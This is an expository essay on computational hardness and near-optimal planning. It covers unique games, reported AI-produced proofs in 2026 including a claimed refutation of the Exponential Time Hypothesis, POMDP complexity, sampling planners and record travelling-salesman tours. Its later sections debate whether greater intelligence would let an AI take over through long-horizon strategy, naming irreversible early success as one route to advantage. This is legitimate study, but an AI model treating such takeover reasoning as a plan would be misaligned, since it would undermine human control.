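Khot conjectured that for any ε above zero, some number of labels makes it NP-hard to distinguish games where some labeling satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games where no labeling satisfies more than ε. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) illustrates this with 1,000 colors as the labels. Random coloring satisfies 0.1% of the rules. If Khot was right, even when some coloring satisfies 99% of the rules, finding one that satisfies 1% can be NP-hard.

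Many results depend on the Unique Games Conjecture. Khot and Oded Regev showed that, if it is true, approximating Vertex Cover within any constant factor below two is NP-hard. Prasad Raghavendra showed that, if it is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better approximation than a standard semidefinite relaxation does for any problem of satisfying as many local constraints as possible.

Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell derived the Max-Cut threshold of 0.878. They replace each node of a unique game with a set of new nodes, one for every string of +1s and −1s that has one position per label. In simplified form, they link strings that differ in about 84.5% of their positions. Dividing the set by the sign at a single position, which stands for one label, cuts about 84.5% of these links. A division that depends only a little on each position, such as a majority vote, cuts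 at most about 74.2%, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 0.878. A cut much better than 74.2% must depend heavily on a few positions, and those positions reveal good labels for the original game.

The ratio of 74.2% to 84.5% is 0.878. These numbers match those at the Goemans–Williamson algorithm's worst angle, 133.6°. In the full construction, the links run between the clouds of different nodes, and their positions line up because every rule pairs labels one to one.

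### Two proofs in autumn 2026

In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and others came close to proving Khot's unique games conjecture. They proved a version in which the label at one end of a link allows two labels at the other. For unique games, this implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some labeling obeys half the rules from games where none obeys more than a fraction ε of them. The conjecture makes the same claim with almost all the rules in place of half.

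On September 11, 2026, friends began asking MIT professor Minzer whether he was about to settle the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports rumors that OpenAI had a proof. Minzer and two graduate students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had finished a related proof in April but were still writing it up. According to Huxiu, they posted a 95-page draft on September 14, with a note that the mathematics was complete but the explanations weren't.

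Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) prove another conjecture from Khot's 2002 paper in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*. In a *4-to-1 game*, a label on one side of a link determines the label on the other, but in the reverse direction four labels are allowed. The possible labels can therefore multiply as one works through the network, so a labeling that obeys every rule can be hard to find even when one exists. They show that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some labeling obeys every rule from games where no labeling obeys more than a fraction ε of them.

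The 2018 proof couldn't give this because it starts from Håstad's linear equations. If a system of linear equations has an exact solution, ordinary elimination finds it quickly, so the hard systems must be ones with no exact solution. Fei and colleagues start from quadratic equations, which are NP-hard to solve even when a solution exists. They add an intermediate test that turns the quadratic equations into linear ones, so the last stage of the older construction can handle them.

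Suppose a university can fit its exams into three time slots without a clash, but nobody has found the timetable. Their result on coloring is that finding a clash-free timetable with *k* slots is NP-hard for every fixed *k* of at least three, even a million. Earlier proofs covered only up to five. The best known algorithm uses a little under *n*^0.2 slots for *n* exams, or about 16 for a million exams, ignoring constant factors.

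On October 6 OpenAI published a proof of the full Unique Games Conjecture, along with a proof of the 2-to-1 version for fully satisfiable games, which is stronger than the MIT result. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the *OpenAI Math Collection* describes a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT formulas to unique games with a fixed number of labels. If the formula is satisfiable, some labeling of the game obeys at least a 1 − ε fraction of the rules, and if it is not, no labeling obeys more than a δ fraction.

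Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, lists the theorem as formalized in Lean and says its main new device is a way of encoding labels. Random noise rarely changes what a genuine label decodes to, but tests can detect that noise in the linear functions that might be mistaken for one. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper very hard to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her calling the new code "some alien craziness". She had expected a proof from a more natural code, and still thinks one may exist.

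The limits for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover don't depend on that code, because OpenAI also proved both directly from older PCP results, without using unique games.

| Problem | Best guarantee of a fast algorithm | NP-hard to guarantee, before autumn 2026 | NP-hard to guarantee now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 of the optimum | more than 0.941 | more than 0.878 |
| Vertex Cover | 2 times the optimum | less than 1.414 | less than 2 |
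| Coloring a 3-colorable network | just under *n*^0.2 colors | 5 colors | any fixed number of colors |

Another of the direct proofs concerns *Min-UnCut*, which has the same best division as Max-Cut but minimizes the links that stay inside the two groups instead of maximizing the links between them. Suppose a network has 1,000 links and the best division cuts 990. A division that cuts 960 achieves 97% of the maximum, but it leaves 40 links uncut, four times the minimum. Guaranteeing a solution within any constant factor of the minimum is NP-hard for Min-UnCut, although Max-Cut has a good constant-factor algorithm. Whether a solution counts as "near-optimal" can therefore depend on which links the score counts.

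### The October 2026 release

The Unique Games proof was a small part of what OpenAI published that day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026, *On mass-produced math*) count 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave to an internal model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. With some exceptions, a result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

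Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* attributes the withdrawals, which were in algebraic geometry, to a misplaced minus sign.

Experts disagreed about the release. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, said it clearly included major advances. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found the papers in his own field too vague to count as proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data for now. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians, called for a boycott of OpenAI and described the release as a demonstration of power instead of scholarship.

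Lean checks every step of a proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem. Johan Commelin, who directs the project that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine that some formalizations appeared to cover weaker statements or only parts of the papers' results. This concern matters less for Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and unique games than for much of the release, because their statements are short, the family has a Lean formalization, and most researchers in the area had used the thresholds as working assumptions for two decades.

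### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Approximation thresholds apply to polynomial-time algorithms. To estimate how much more time a planner would need to do better, researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the belief that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999.

Trying every assignment to a formula's *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, gives the example of a faster algorithm that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985, whose running time grows like 1.618^*n*. For 100 variables, that is about 8 × 10²⁰ steps instead of 1.3 × 10³⁰. The running time is still exponential, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis it would remain so after every later improvement.

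On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks this limit, and Anthropic published an independent one dated the same day. Both count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which also shows whether any exist. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives a small example of how one of OpenAI's methods works.

Suppose three on/off switches must obey two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 is on, and switch 2 or switch 3 is on. Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Because both rules involve switch 2, one can't find this number by counting the good settings for each rule separately and multiplying. That shortcut works when the rules involve separate switches, and it would save an enormous amount of work on formulas with many rules.

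The algorithm adds a variable, *T*. Where the second rule refers to switch 2, it now uses a weighted mixture of switches 2 and 3, with weights 1 − *T* and *T*. At *T* = 0, the problem is unchanged. At *T* = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the two rules can be counted separately. The first has three good settings and the second has one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes linearly with *T*, with a slope of −2, so at *T* = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

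For a large formula the line becomes a polynomial curve of high degree. The algorithm measures the curve at several dial positions where the formula nearly splits, then reconstructs the curve's value at zero. Finding the slopes and tracking the few connections that remain at each position both take a lot of computation. OpenAI's construction balances these two tasks so that the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

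The algorithm beats exhaustive search only on absurdly large inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with the stated running time is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method with the adjustable setting needs even larger inputs, of at least 2^(10^10) variables.

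Dias and Lima asked when the proven running time beats 2^*n*. OpenAI's paper doesn't specify the constant in its exponent. If it were 2, the general bound would become useful at about 10³² variables, and if it were 3, at about 10¹²⁶. When Dias and Lima traced the constants for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, they found that the guarantee begins to help only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could store such a formula. For any formula that people can write down, the 1985 algorithm has a much better guarantee.

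### Which lower bounds fell

Hundreds of papers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to show that the known algorithms for other problems were about as fast as possible. Some of those conclusions are now false. For example, *Vertex Cover* has an algorithm that takes less than exponential time in the number of nodes, because one can translate the problem into 3-SAT without making it much larger. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives another example, *Independent Set*, the problem of finding the largest group of nodes with no links between them.

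The new algorithm may not speed up problems whose solutions must form one connected piece. The obvious way to describe connectedness in a formula takes about *n* log *n* variables for *n* nodes, and the extra variables cancel the algorithm's small saving. The old lower bounds for these problems are no longer proven, but they may still be true.

Many bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 conjecture that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(*L*^(1−ε)), where *L* is the length of the formula and ε is any constant above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they shrink the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of *L*. For scale, *n*^0.99 is about 871,000 when *n* is a million.

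| Problem | Running times excluded under ETH | Running times excluded under SH |
|---|---|---|
| 3-coloring a network of *n* nodes | 2^o(*n*) | 2^O(*n*^(1−ε)) |
| Traveling salesman with *n* stops in the plane | 2^o(√*n*) | 2^O(*n*^(1/2−ε)) |
| *k* × *k* Clique | 2^o(*k* log *k*) | 2^O(*k*^(1−ε)) |

Here o(*n*) means any function that grows more slowly than *n*, and O(*n*) means one that grows no faster than a constant times *n*.

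In *k* × *k* Clique, nodes form a square grid, and the task is to choose one node from each row so that every pair of chosen nodes is linked. Because SH can't distinguish *k* from *k* log *k*, much of the old bound is lost. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes Szeider's suggestion to adopt the old bound for this problem as a new hypothesis, which would restore several other bounds. Molter instead recovers many bounds from a standard assumption about finding cliques of a fixed size.

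The refutation also showed that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Researchers had used that hypothesis to argue that textbook methods for many polynomial-time problems are close to the fastest possible. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that the field needs lower bounds that don't rest on any hypothesis, but concedes that current techniques are far from proving them for general computers. Brunner and colleagues have a list of weaker hypotheses to use if SH is refuted too.

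The thresholds for Max-3SAT, Set Cover, Clique, Max-Cut and Vertex Cover were never at risk, because they rely only on P ≠ NP. Some other approximation results relied on ETH, such as the one for finding the *k* nodes of a network with the most links among them. That result still holds under SH, with a slightly smaller factor.

By late November researchers were using the algorithms to prove other theorems. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) applies them to a protocol in which a powerful computer convinces a weak one that it has counted a formula's solutions correctly. This too is a result about very large inputs. The refutation has so far not improved the solvers that companies use for scheduling and chip design. It has not harmed those companies either, because their solvers never relied on ETH being true.

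### What remains possible

The hardness proofs construct their difficult instances by translating logical formulas, and a real delivery round or exam timetable may look nothing like those instances. An algorithm could therefore find near-optimal answers to every instance a company ever meets without contradicting any theorem.

The thresholds also describe what happens as instances grow without limit. Guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the optimum for Max-3SAT is NP-hard in general, but with 40 variables, a computer can find the exact optimum by checking all 1.1 trillion assignments.

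Extra computing time helps much more with some problems than with others. Brunner and colleagues show that, if SH holds, no algorithm can guarantee a certain constant ratio for Max-3SAT in time 2^(*m*^(1−ε)), where *m* is the number of clauses. Guaranteeing that ratio therefore takes almost as long as solving the problem exactly. Unique games are easier. In 2010 Arora, Boaz Barak and Steurer found an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(*n*^ε) time and finds a labeling that obeys a fraction 1 − ε of the rules, provided that some labeling obeys a sufficiently larger fraction. For small ε, this is far below exponential time, though still above polynomial. An organization with a thousand times more computing power than its rivals could use such an algorithm on larger instances, even though the same NP-hardness theorem applies to all of them.

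People can also change the problem. A university that can't find a three-slot timetable may offer two sittings of the exam that causes the most clashes, or move a few students to a different course. Each change removes links from the network, and after enough changes a simple method may find a workable timetable.

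## How hard is near-optimal planning under uncertainty?

A dispatcher planning a delivery route usually knows every distance before the van leaves. Most planning involves more uncertainty. Roads close, customers aren't home, and each choice changes the options that follow. Planning is harder when it takes several steps, harder still when the planner can't see the whole situation, and sometimes impossible when there is no deadline.

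### Plans too long to check

In *classical planning*, the planner knows everything and every action works as expected. The state of the world is a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the van is at the depot". Each action requires some conditions to hold and changes others. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest questions in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

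These problems are so hard because their plans can be very long. With *n* conditions there are up to 2^*n* states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes about 18 quintillion moves, so nobody could check a solution by reading it.

A computer can check whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. To check whether the goal is at most 1,000 steps away, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether each half can be completed in 500 steps. It splits those halves in the same way, and after ten rounds only single actions remain. The computer therefore stores only ten halfway points at a time, but trying every possible halfway point can take exponential time.

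The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it is NP-hard, but whether it is NP-complete is still open, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

Accepting a longer plan sometimes removes the difficulty. In the *blocks world*, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the arm can always put the blocks on the table and build the required stacks from the bottom up. If it leaves alone any block that is already in its final place with only correctly placed blocks below it, it moves every other block at most twice. Any plan must move each of those other blocks at least once, so this plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

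### Chance and hidden information

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models planning when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. Because the same action can lead to different states, the planner looks for a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

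*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with a robot in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. The robot can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the robot hits an end wall, it stays where it is. If it can see which cell it is in, it should go east from cells 1 and 2 and west from cell 4. For larger Markov decision processes, dynamic programming finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states.

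Now suppose cells 1, 2 and 4 look identical. This makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. The robot can keep a *belief state*, which is a probability for each cell. At first, it has a one-in-three chance of being in each of these cells. If it goes east and doesn't reach the goal, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 become 10%, 45% and 45%. If it goes east again and still doesn't reach the goal, they become 10%, 16% and 74%. The robot is now probably in cell 4, past the goal, and should turn around.

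A robot without memory can't do this because it has to take the same action in every cell that looks the same. If it always goes east, it will keep bumping into the wall in cell 4 until a move happens to fail. Memory solves that problem but makes complete plans enormous. With two possible observations at each step, a plan covering 20 steps needs instructions for about a million observation histories.

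### Near-optimal policies are hard to find too

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that settling for a near-optimal policy does not make POMDPs tractable. For any ε below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, on every POMDP with non-negative rewards, at least a fraction 1 − ε of what the best policy of the same kind earns. This rules out even a guarantee of 1% of the optimum.

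| What the policy can use | Horizon | When such an algorithm exists |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | Finite | Only if P = NP |
| Observation and time | Finite | Only if P = NP, even if the agent observes nothing |
| Full history of observations | Finite | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Current observation only | Infinite | Only if P = NP |
| Time or full history | Infinite, average reward | Never, even with unlimited computing time |

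When a policy can depend on the full history and the horizon is finite, the result is about estimating the best policy's value, because writing out the policy can take exponential space.

The proof for policies that use only the current observation is a gap reduction from 3-SAT. The agent goes through the clauses of a formula. At each step it sees only the name of a variable and answers "true" or "false". Because it has no memory, it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same name, so its policy assigns one truth value to each variable. It earns 200 if the answers satisfy every clause and 1 otherwise. If the formula is satisfiable, an algorithm that guarantees 1% of the optimum must find a policy that earns at least 2. Only a satisfying assignment earns that much, so the algorithm would solve 3-SAT.

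Lusena and colleagues use a similar argument to show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy even as good as the average one. This result depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that remembered its place in the formula could answer differently in different clauses and always collect the 200.

The proof for agents that observe nothing does not have this loophole. In each round, the environment picks one clause at random without revealing it, and the agent names a value for each variable in turn. The agent fails if those values make the clause false. If the formula has ten clauses and no assignment satisfies all of them, the agent passes a round with probability at most 90%. The proof chains 100 such rounds together and rewards the agent only if it passes them all, which reduces its chance of success to at most about 0.003%. If the formula is satisfiable,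 a plan that names a satisfying assignment in every round always succeeds.

Lusena and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results and that existing algorithms can be fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs. They also mention that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed margin of the best policy's value if the number of states that look alike is below a fixed limit and the reward is the probability of reaching a goal.

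### When no algorithm exists

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that the problem of deciding whether there is a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can always solve it. A computer can try all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on. It will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

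Planning under uncertainty can be undecidable even in a simple world. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2025) constructed a machine with seven states for which no algorithm can always decide whether some sequence of inputs gives more than a 1/7 chance of ending in a particular state. Only the starting probabilities vary between instances.

Planning can be undecidable only if plans can be unlimited in length. With a deadline, a computer could in principle check every plan. If rewards shrink by a fixed percentage with each step of delay, a computer can also get as close to the best value as the user wants, because distant rewards hardly matter. Real planners have deadlines, so the exponential growth in computation is usually the bigger obstacle.

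### Looking ahead by sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) presents a way to act almost optimally in a Markov decision process with any number of states, even infinitely many. The agent must observe the current state and have a simulator that returns a reward and a random next state for any given state and action.

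1. From the current state, the algorithm simulates each of the *k* available actions *C* times.
2. It does the same from every resulting state, and continues until the tree is *H* steps deep.
3. Working back from the bottom, it estimates each action's value by averaging over its samples, and each state's value by taking its best action.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate at the top, and the algorithm starts again from the state that follows.

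The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because the algorithm only has to estimate averages, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. But each extra step of depth multiplies the work by *kC*, so the total for depth *H* is about (*kC*)^*H*.

With two actions and three samples of each, every state in the tree leads to six more. The table's figures are for a computer that simulates a billion steps per second.

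| Steps ahead | States at the bottom of the tree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 8 microseconds |
| 10 | 60 million | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 42 days |
| 30 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 7 million years |

A computer a million times faster could look fewer than eight steps further ahead in the same time.

Three samples are far too few for the theorem's guarantee. Suppose there are two actions, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and the agent may lose up to a tenth of the highest possible total. The paper's formulas then require a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, which comes to more than 10⁸⁷⁰ simulated steps.

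On some problems, any planner that has only a simulator, even a superintelligent one, needs exponentially many simulated steps. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree of left-or-right choices in which the only reward is at one random endpoint, *H* steps down. The planner gets no clues to the reward's location along the way, so finding it takes on the order of 2^*H* simulated steps.

Most environments contain hints about how good a state is. A chess player can see that losing a queen is bad without playing to checkmate, and an algorithm that can estimate a state's value can stop its search early. The search also shrinks when actions have predictable results or many paths lead to the same few states.

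A planner can also search for the best strategy of a limited kind, such as rules with little memory. Kearns, Mansour and Ng show in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that choosing well from such a set can take a finite amount of simulation, even for an infinitely large POMDP. The chosen strategy will be close to the best in the set, though a strategy outside the set may be much better.

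### Acting, observing and replanning

Step 4 of the sampling algorithm saves a great deal of work because the agent chooses one action, sees what happens and plans again from there, instead of preparing for everything that might happen over 20 steps. In the example above, looking five steps ahead before each of 20 actions involves about 156,000 states in all, while looking 20 steps ahead once involves 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Delivery drivers do something similar when they reach a closed road and find a new route from there.

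Replanning works when warning signs appear within the range of the search and the agent can recover from its mistakes. The tree with one hidden reward meets neither condition. If the tree is 20 steps deep and the agent looks five steps ahead, it has to guess the first 15 turns, with a 1 in 32,768 chance of getting them all right. By the time it can see that the reward isn't below it, it can't go back. If it could, it would still be able to reach the reward after a wrong turn, but would take longer.

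Even a small risk of an irreversible mistake adds up over many steps. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. If its chance at each step is 99.9%, it has a 90% chance of getting through all 100. A more careful or better-informed agent can therefore gain a lot over a long sequence of dangerous steps, even if its advantage at each step looks tiny.

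Agents can also gather information before committing to a choice. *Tiger* describes a standard POMDP in which one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent can open a door or, for a small penalty, listen for the tiger. If listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time, two matching results raise the agent's confidence to 97%. The agent never needs to search far ahead, because it can put off opening a door until it knows enough.

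### Does intelligence help less over long horizons?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that greater intelligence gives little advantage in long-term strategy. They expect AI to outperform people at tasks whose results others can evaluate on their own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They think running a company or a country over many years is different because the outcome depends on many agents who are hard to predict. Forecasting errors grow with time, they argue, until even the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb and extra intelligence stops helping.

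They also argue that people facing an AI strategist would have AI help of their own. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. If AI's main strength is in short tasks, both firms have that strength.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

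This is weak evidence about machines, because it covers only the human range and shows whom companies appoint, not how a far more capable leader would perform. The same data also point the other way, since average scores rise from 0.4 standard deviations for the heads of the smallest firms in the table to 0.6 for medium-sized firms and 0.85 for the largest. Barak and Edelman answer that companies are unlikely to be overlooking better candidates, given executives' high pay.

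Weather forecasting, their main example of a limited horizon, has since become a good test. In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AI model's five-day forecasts of cyclone tracks were about as accurate as the 3.5-day forecasts of the leading physics-based system. That is a large gain for the field, but it supports the claim that returns diminish, since a much better method added only a day and a half. It also shows that the point at which forecasts stop being useful isn't fixed. An extra day and a half of warning can be enough to evacuate a city.

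Forecasts of human affairs bear more directly on the dispute. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of predicting events. GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested, had an average error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Newer models may well have closed that gap. Answering "50%" to every question scores 0.25, so skill clearly matters on such questions. But most of them concern the following days or months, so the comparison can't show whether a better forecaster would have any advantage over a ten-year horizon.

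### Controlling what one can't predict

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a reply that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. In Dyson's paraphrase, we will predict all stable processes, and all "processes that are unstable we shall control."

Balancing a broom on one's hand shows how this can work. Suppose any deviation from upright doubles every second. Uncorrected, an error of one millimeter would grow to about a kilometer in 20 seconds, so predicting the broom's position that far ahead is hopeless. But a person can keep the deviation within two millimeters by measuring it to within a millimeter and correcting it every second. If they correct it only every five seconds, it can reach 32 millimeters. The person needs quick observations and a strong enough hand, but no long-range forecast.

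Von Neumann hoped to control the weather, a hope Dyson judged a failure. A small push changes a chaotic weather system, but usually into another unpredictable pattern rather than the desired one. Control requires interventions that have predictable effects for at least a short time and act faster than errors grow. Economies and political systems allow some interventions of this kind, such as central banks setting interest rates, but other people are intervening in the same systems.

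The reply therefore refutes one step of Barak and Edelman's argument. An agent can pursue a goal over many years without predicting those years, by repeatedly observing and correcting its course. Their other step still holds, because observing and correcting are short-term skills that people with AI tools would also have. An AI system would gain an advantage only if it observed more, reacted faster or had better means of influencing events than its AI-assisted rivals, or if it made an early success irreversible.

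Tests of AI agents have begun to measure this kind of long-term control. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, published Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for months, ordering stock and setting prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while a person reached $844 in a single attempt. But in its worst run the model sold nothing. Failures typically began with a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had already arrived, and the models rarely recovered.

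A year later Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a harder version that lasts a simulated year. The mistakes of 2025 were therefore not a lasting barrier to long tasks, and careful management over many steps was clearly profitable. However, the simulated market is much more stable than a real one, and the person in the first test had no AI help. An AI-run firm would face a harder opponent in the AI-assisted firm that Barak and Edelman imagine.

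## How close to the optimum do solvers come in practice?

Nobody knows the most money a vending machine business could make in a year, so we can't tell from Vending-Bench scores how much better the models could have done. For routing, packing and scheduling problems, researchers can often calculate a limit on how much a solution could be improved, even without knowing the optimum. The optimum lies between the value of a heuristic's solution and the bound from a relaxation, so if the two are equal, the solution is optimal. Some tours of millions of stops are within 0.001% of the bound, while some assignment problems with only 35 items have had gaps above 8%.

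### Finding a good tour

*Local search* starts with a complete tour and improves it through small changes. Suppose four stops are the corners of a rectangle 4 km long and 3 km wide, and the van drives both diagonals and both short sides, 16 km in all. Replacing the diagonals with the long sides gives a tour of 14 km. A program can try such two-leg swaps until none shortens the tour, which is then a *local optimum*. It's typically about 5% longer than the best tour, because shortening it further would mean changing more than two legs at once.

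In 1973 Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published a way to make larger changes without trying every combination.

1. The algorithm removes a leg from the tour, which leaves two loose ends.
2. It connects one loose end to a nearby stop. That stop now has one leg too many, so the algorithm removes one, which creates a new loose end.
3. It repeats step 2 for as long as the removed legs are longer in total than the added ones.
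4. After each repetition, it checks whether joining the two loose ends would give a shorter tour than the original, and it keeps the best tour it finds.

One chain of changes can replace many legs, and some of the intermediate tours may be longer than the original. This lets the search escape from tours that no two-leg swap would improve.

Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University wrote the best-known version, *LKH*. Its basic step replaces up to five legs, and it considers only about five candidate neighbors for each stop. It ranks candidates by how much longer a structure much like the minimum spanning tree would become if it had to include the leg to that neighbor, rather than simply picking the nearest stops. LKH can also merge the results of many runs. Legs that all the good tours share are probably right, so the program concentrates on the places where the tours differ.

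In December 2024 Helsgaun received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, within an hour he had a tour 0.09% longer than the optimum. By the next day he had merged 47 LKH tours into one that takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, to walk. Three months later, the team proved that no shorter tour exists.

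### Proving that no tour is shorter

The proof starts from a relaxation that lets a tour use fractions of legs. Each leg gets a number between 0 and 1, the numbers on the legs at each stop must add up to two, and the total length must be as small as possible. *Linear programming*, a method for optimizing under simple constraints like these, solves such problems quickly. The mathematician William Cook, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, says the program may "send half a salesman along both branches of the fork".

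The first relaxation allows solutions that aren't tours. If six stops form two distant clusters of three, the shortest solution is two separate triangles. The solver then adds a constraint that the values of the legs leaving each cluster must add up to at least two. This is a *cutting plane*, a constraint that every tour satisfies but the current solution violates. The solver finds the new optimum, looks for another violated constraint, and repeats, and each round can raise the bound.

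There are exponentially many possible clusters, but a solver usually needs constraints for only a small share of them. However, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed instances that need exponentially many. The running time of Concorde, the leading exact solver for the problem, grows exponentially with the size of these instances, even though the relaxation's bound is very close to the optimum.

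When cutting planes stop helping, the solver *branches* by dividing the possible tours into two groups and computing a bound for each. The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* describes an example from a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores. LKH had found a tour of 35,578,434 seconds, and one version of the relaxation gave a bound 4,147 seconds lower. In that relaxation, the legs leaving a certain region added up to 2.8. A real tour must enter and leave the region an even number of times, so every tour has either at most two such legs or at least four. The solver added each condition in turn, and both resulting bounds were higher. The lower one was 1,526 seconds below the tour, so a single branching step removed more than 60% of the gap.

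The solver repeats this with each group and discards a group once its bound shows that it can't contain a shorter tour. When no groups remain, the shortest tour found is optimal. Computer scientists call the whole method *branch and cut*. The successful run on the Japanese stores took 113,651 subproblems and about 23 years of processor time, spread over a network of servers.

For the Korean bars, Cook's team spent more effort on each split and compared 16 options before choosing one. It finished with only 2,121 subproblems, although the instance had twice as many stops. The team doesn't know whether the new strategy was better or just lucky, because repeating such runs takes too much computing time. The full computation took about 44 years of processor time.

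LKH found the best Korean tour in about a day, so nearly all of that effort went into proving that the tour was optimal. Someone who only needs a good route can skip the proof, but finding out whether a smarter planner could do better requires the proof or at least a tight bound.

### The record tours

Using branch and cut, researchers found the shortest tour of 15,112 German cities in 2001 and of 24,978 Swedish cities in 2004, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tours*. In 2006 they solved an instance with 85,900 points, which came from chip design at Bell Laboratories. The Washington Post once wrote that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities, which would be roughly right if the laptop had to check every route.

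The Korean tour is slightly smaller but is the largest solved instance based on a road map. For straight-line distances, the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists a larger optimal tour, of 119,614 stars.

For larger instances, a small gap usually remains. The best-known example is a tour of 1,904,711 cities, towns and research bases around the world. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a tour within 0.0474% of the optimum as evidence that hard problems have very good approximate solutions. It says this tour existed by 2007, but the tour lengths in the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* imply that it dates from October 2011. Only the lower bound on the optimal length, which is used to calculate the gap, dates from 2007.

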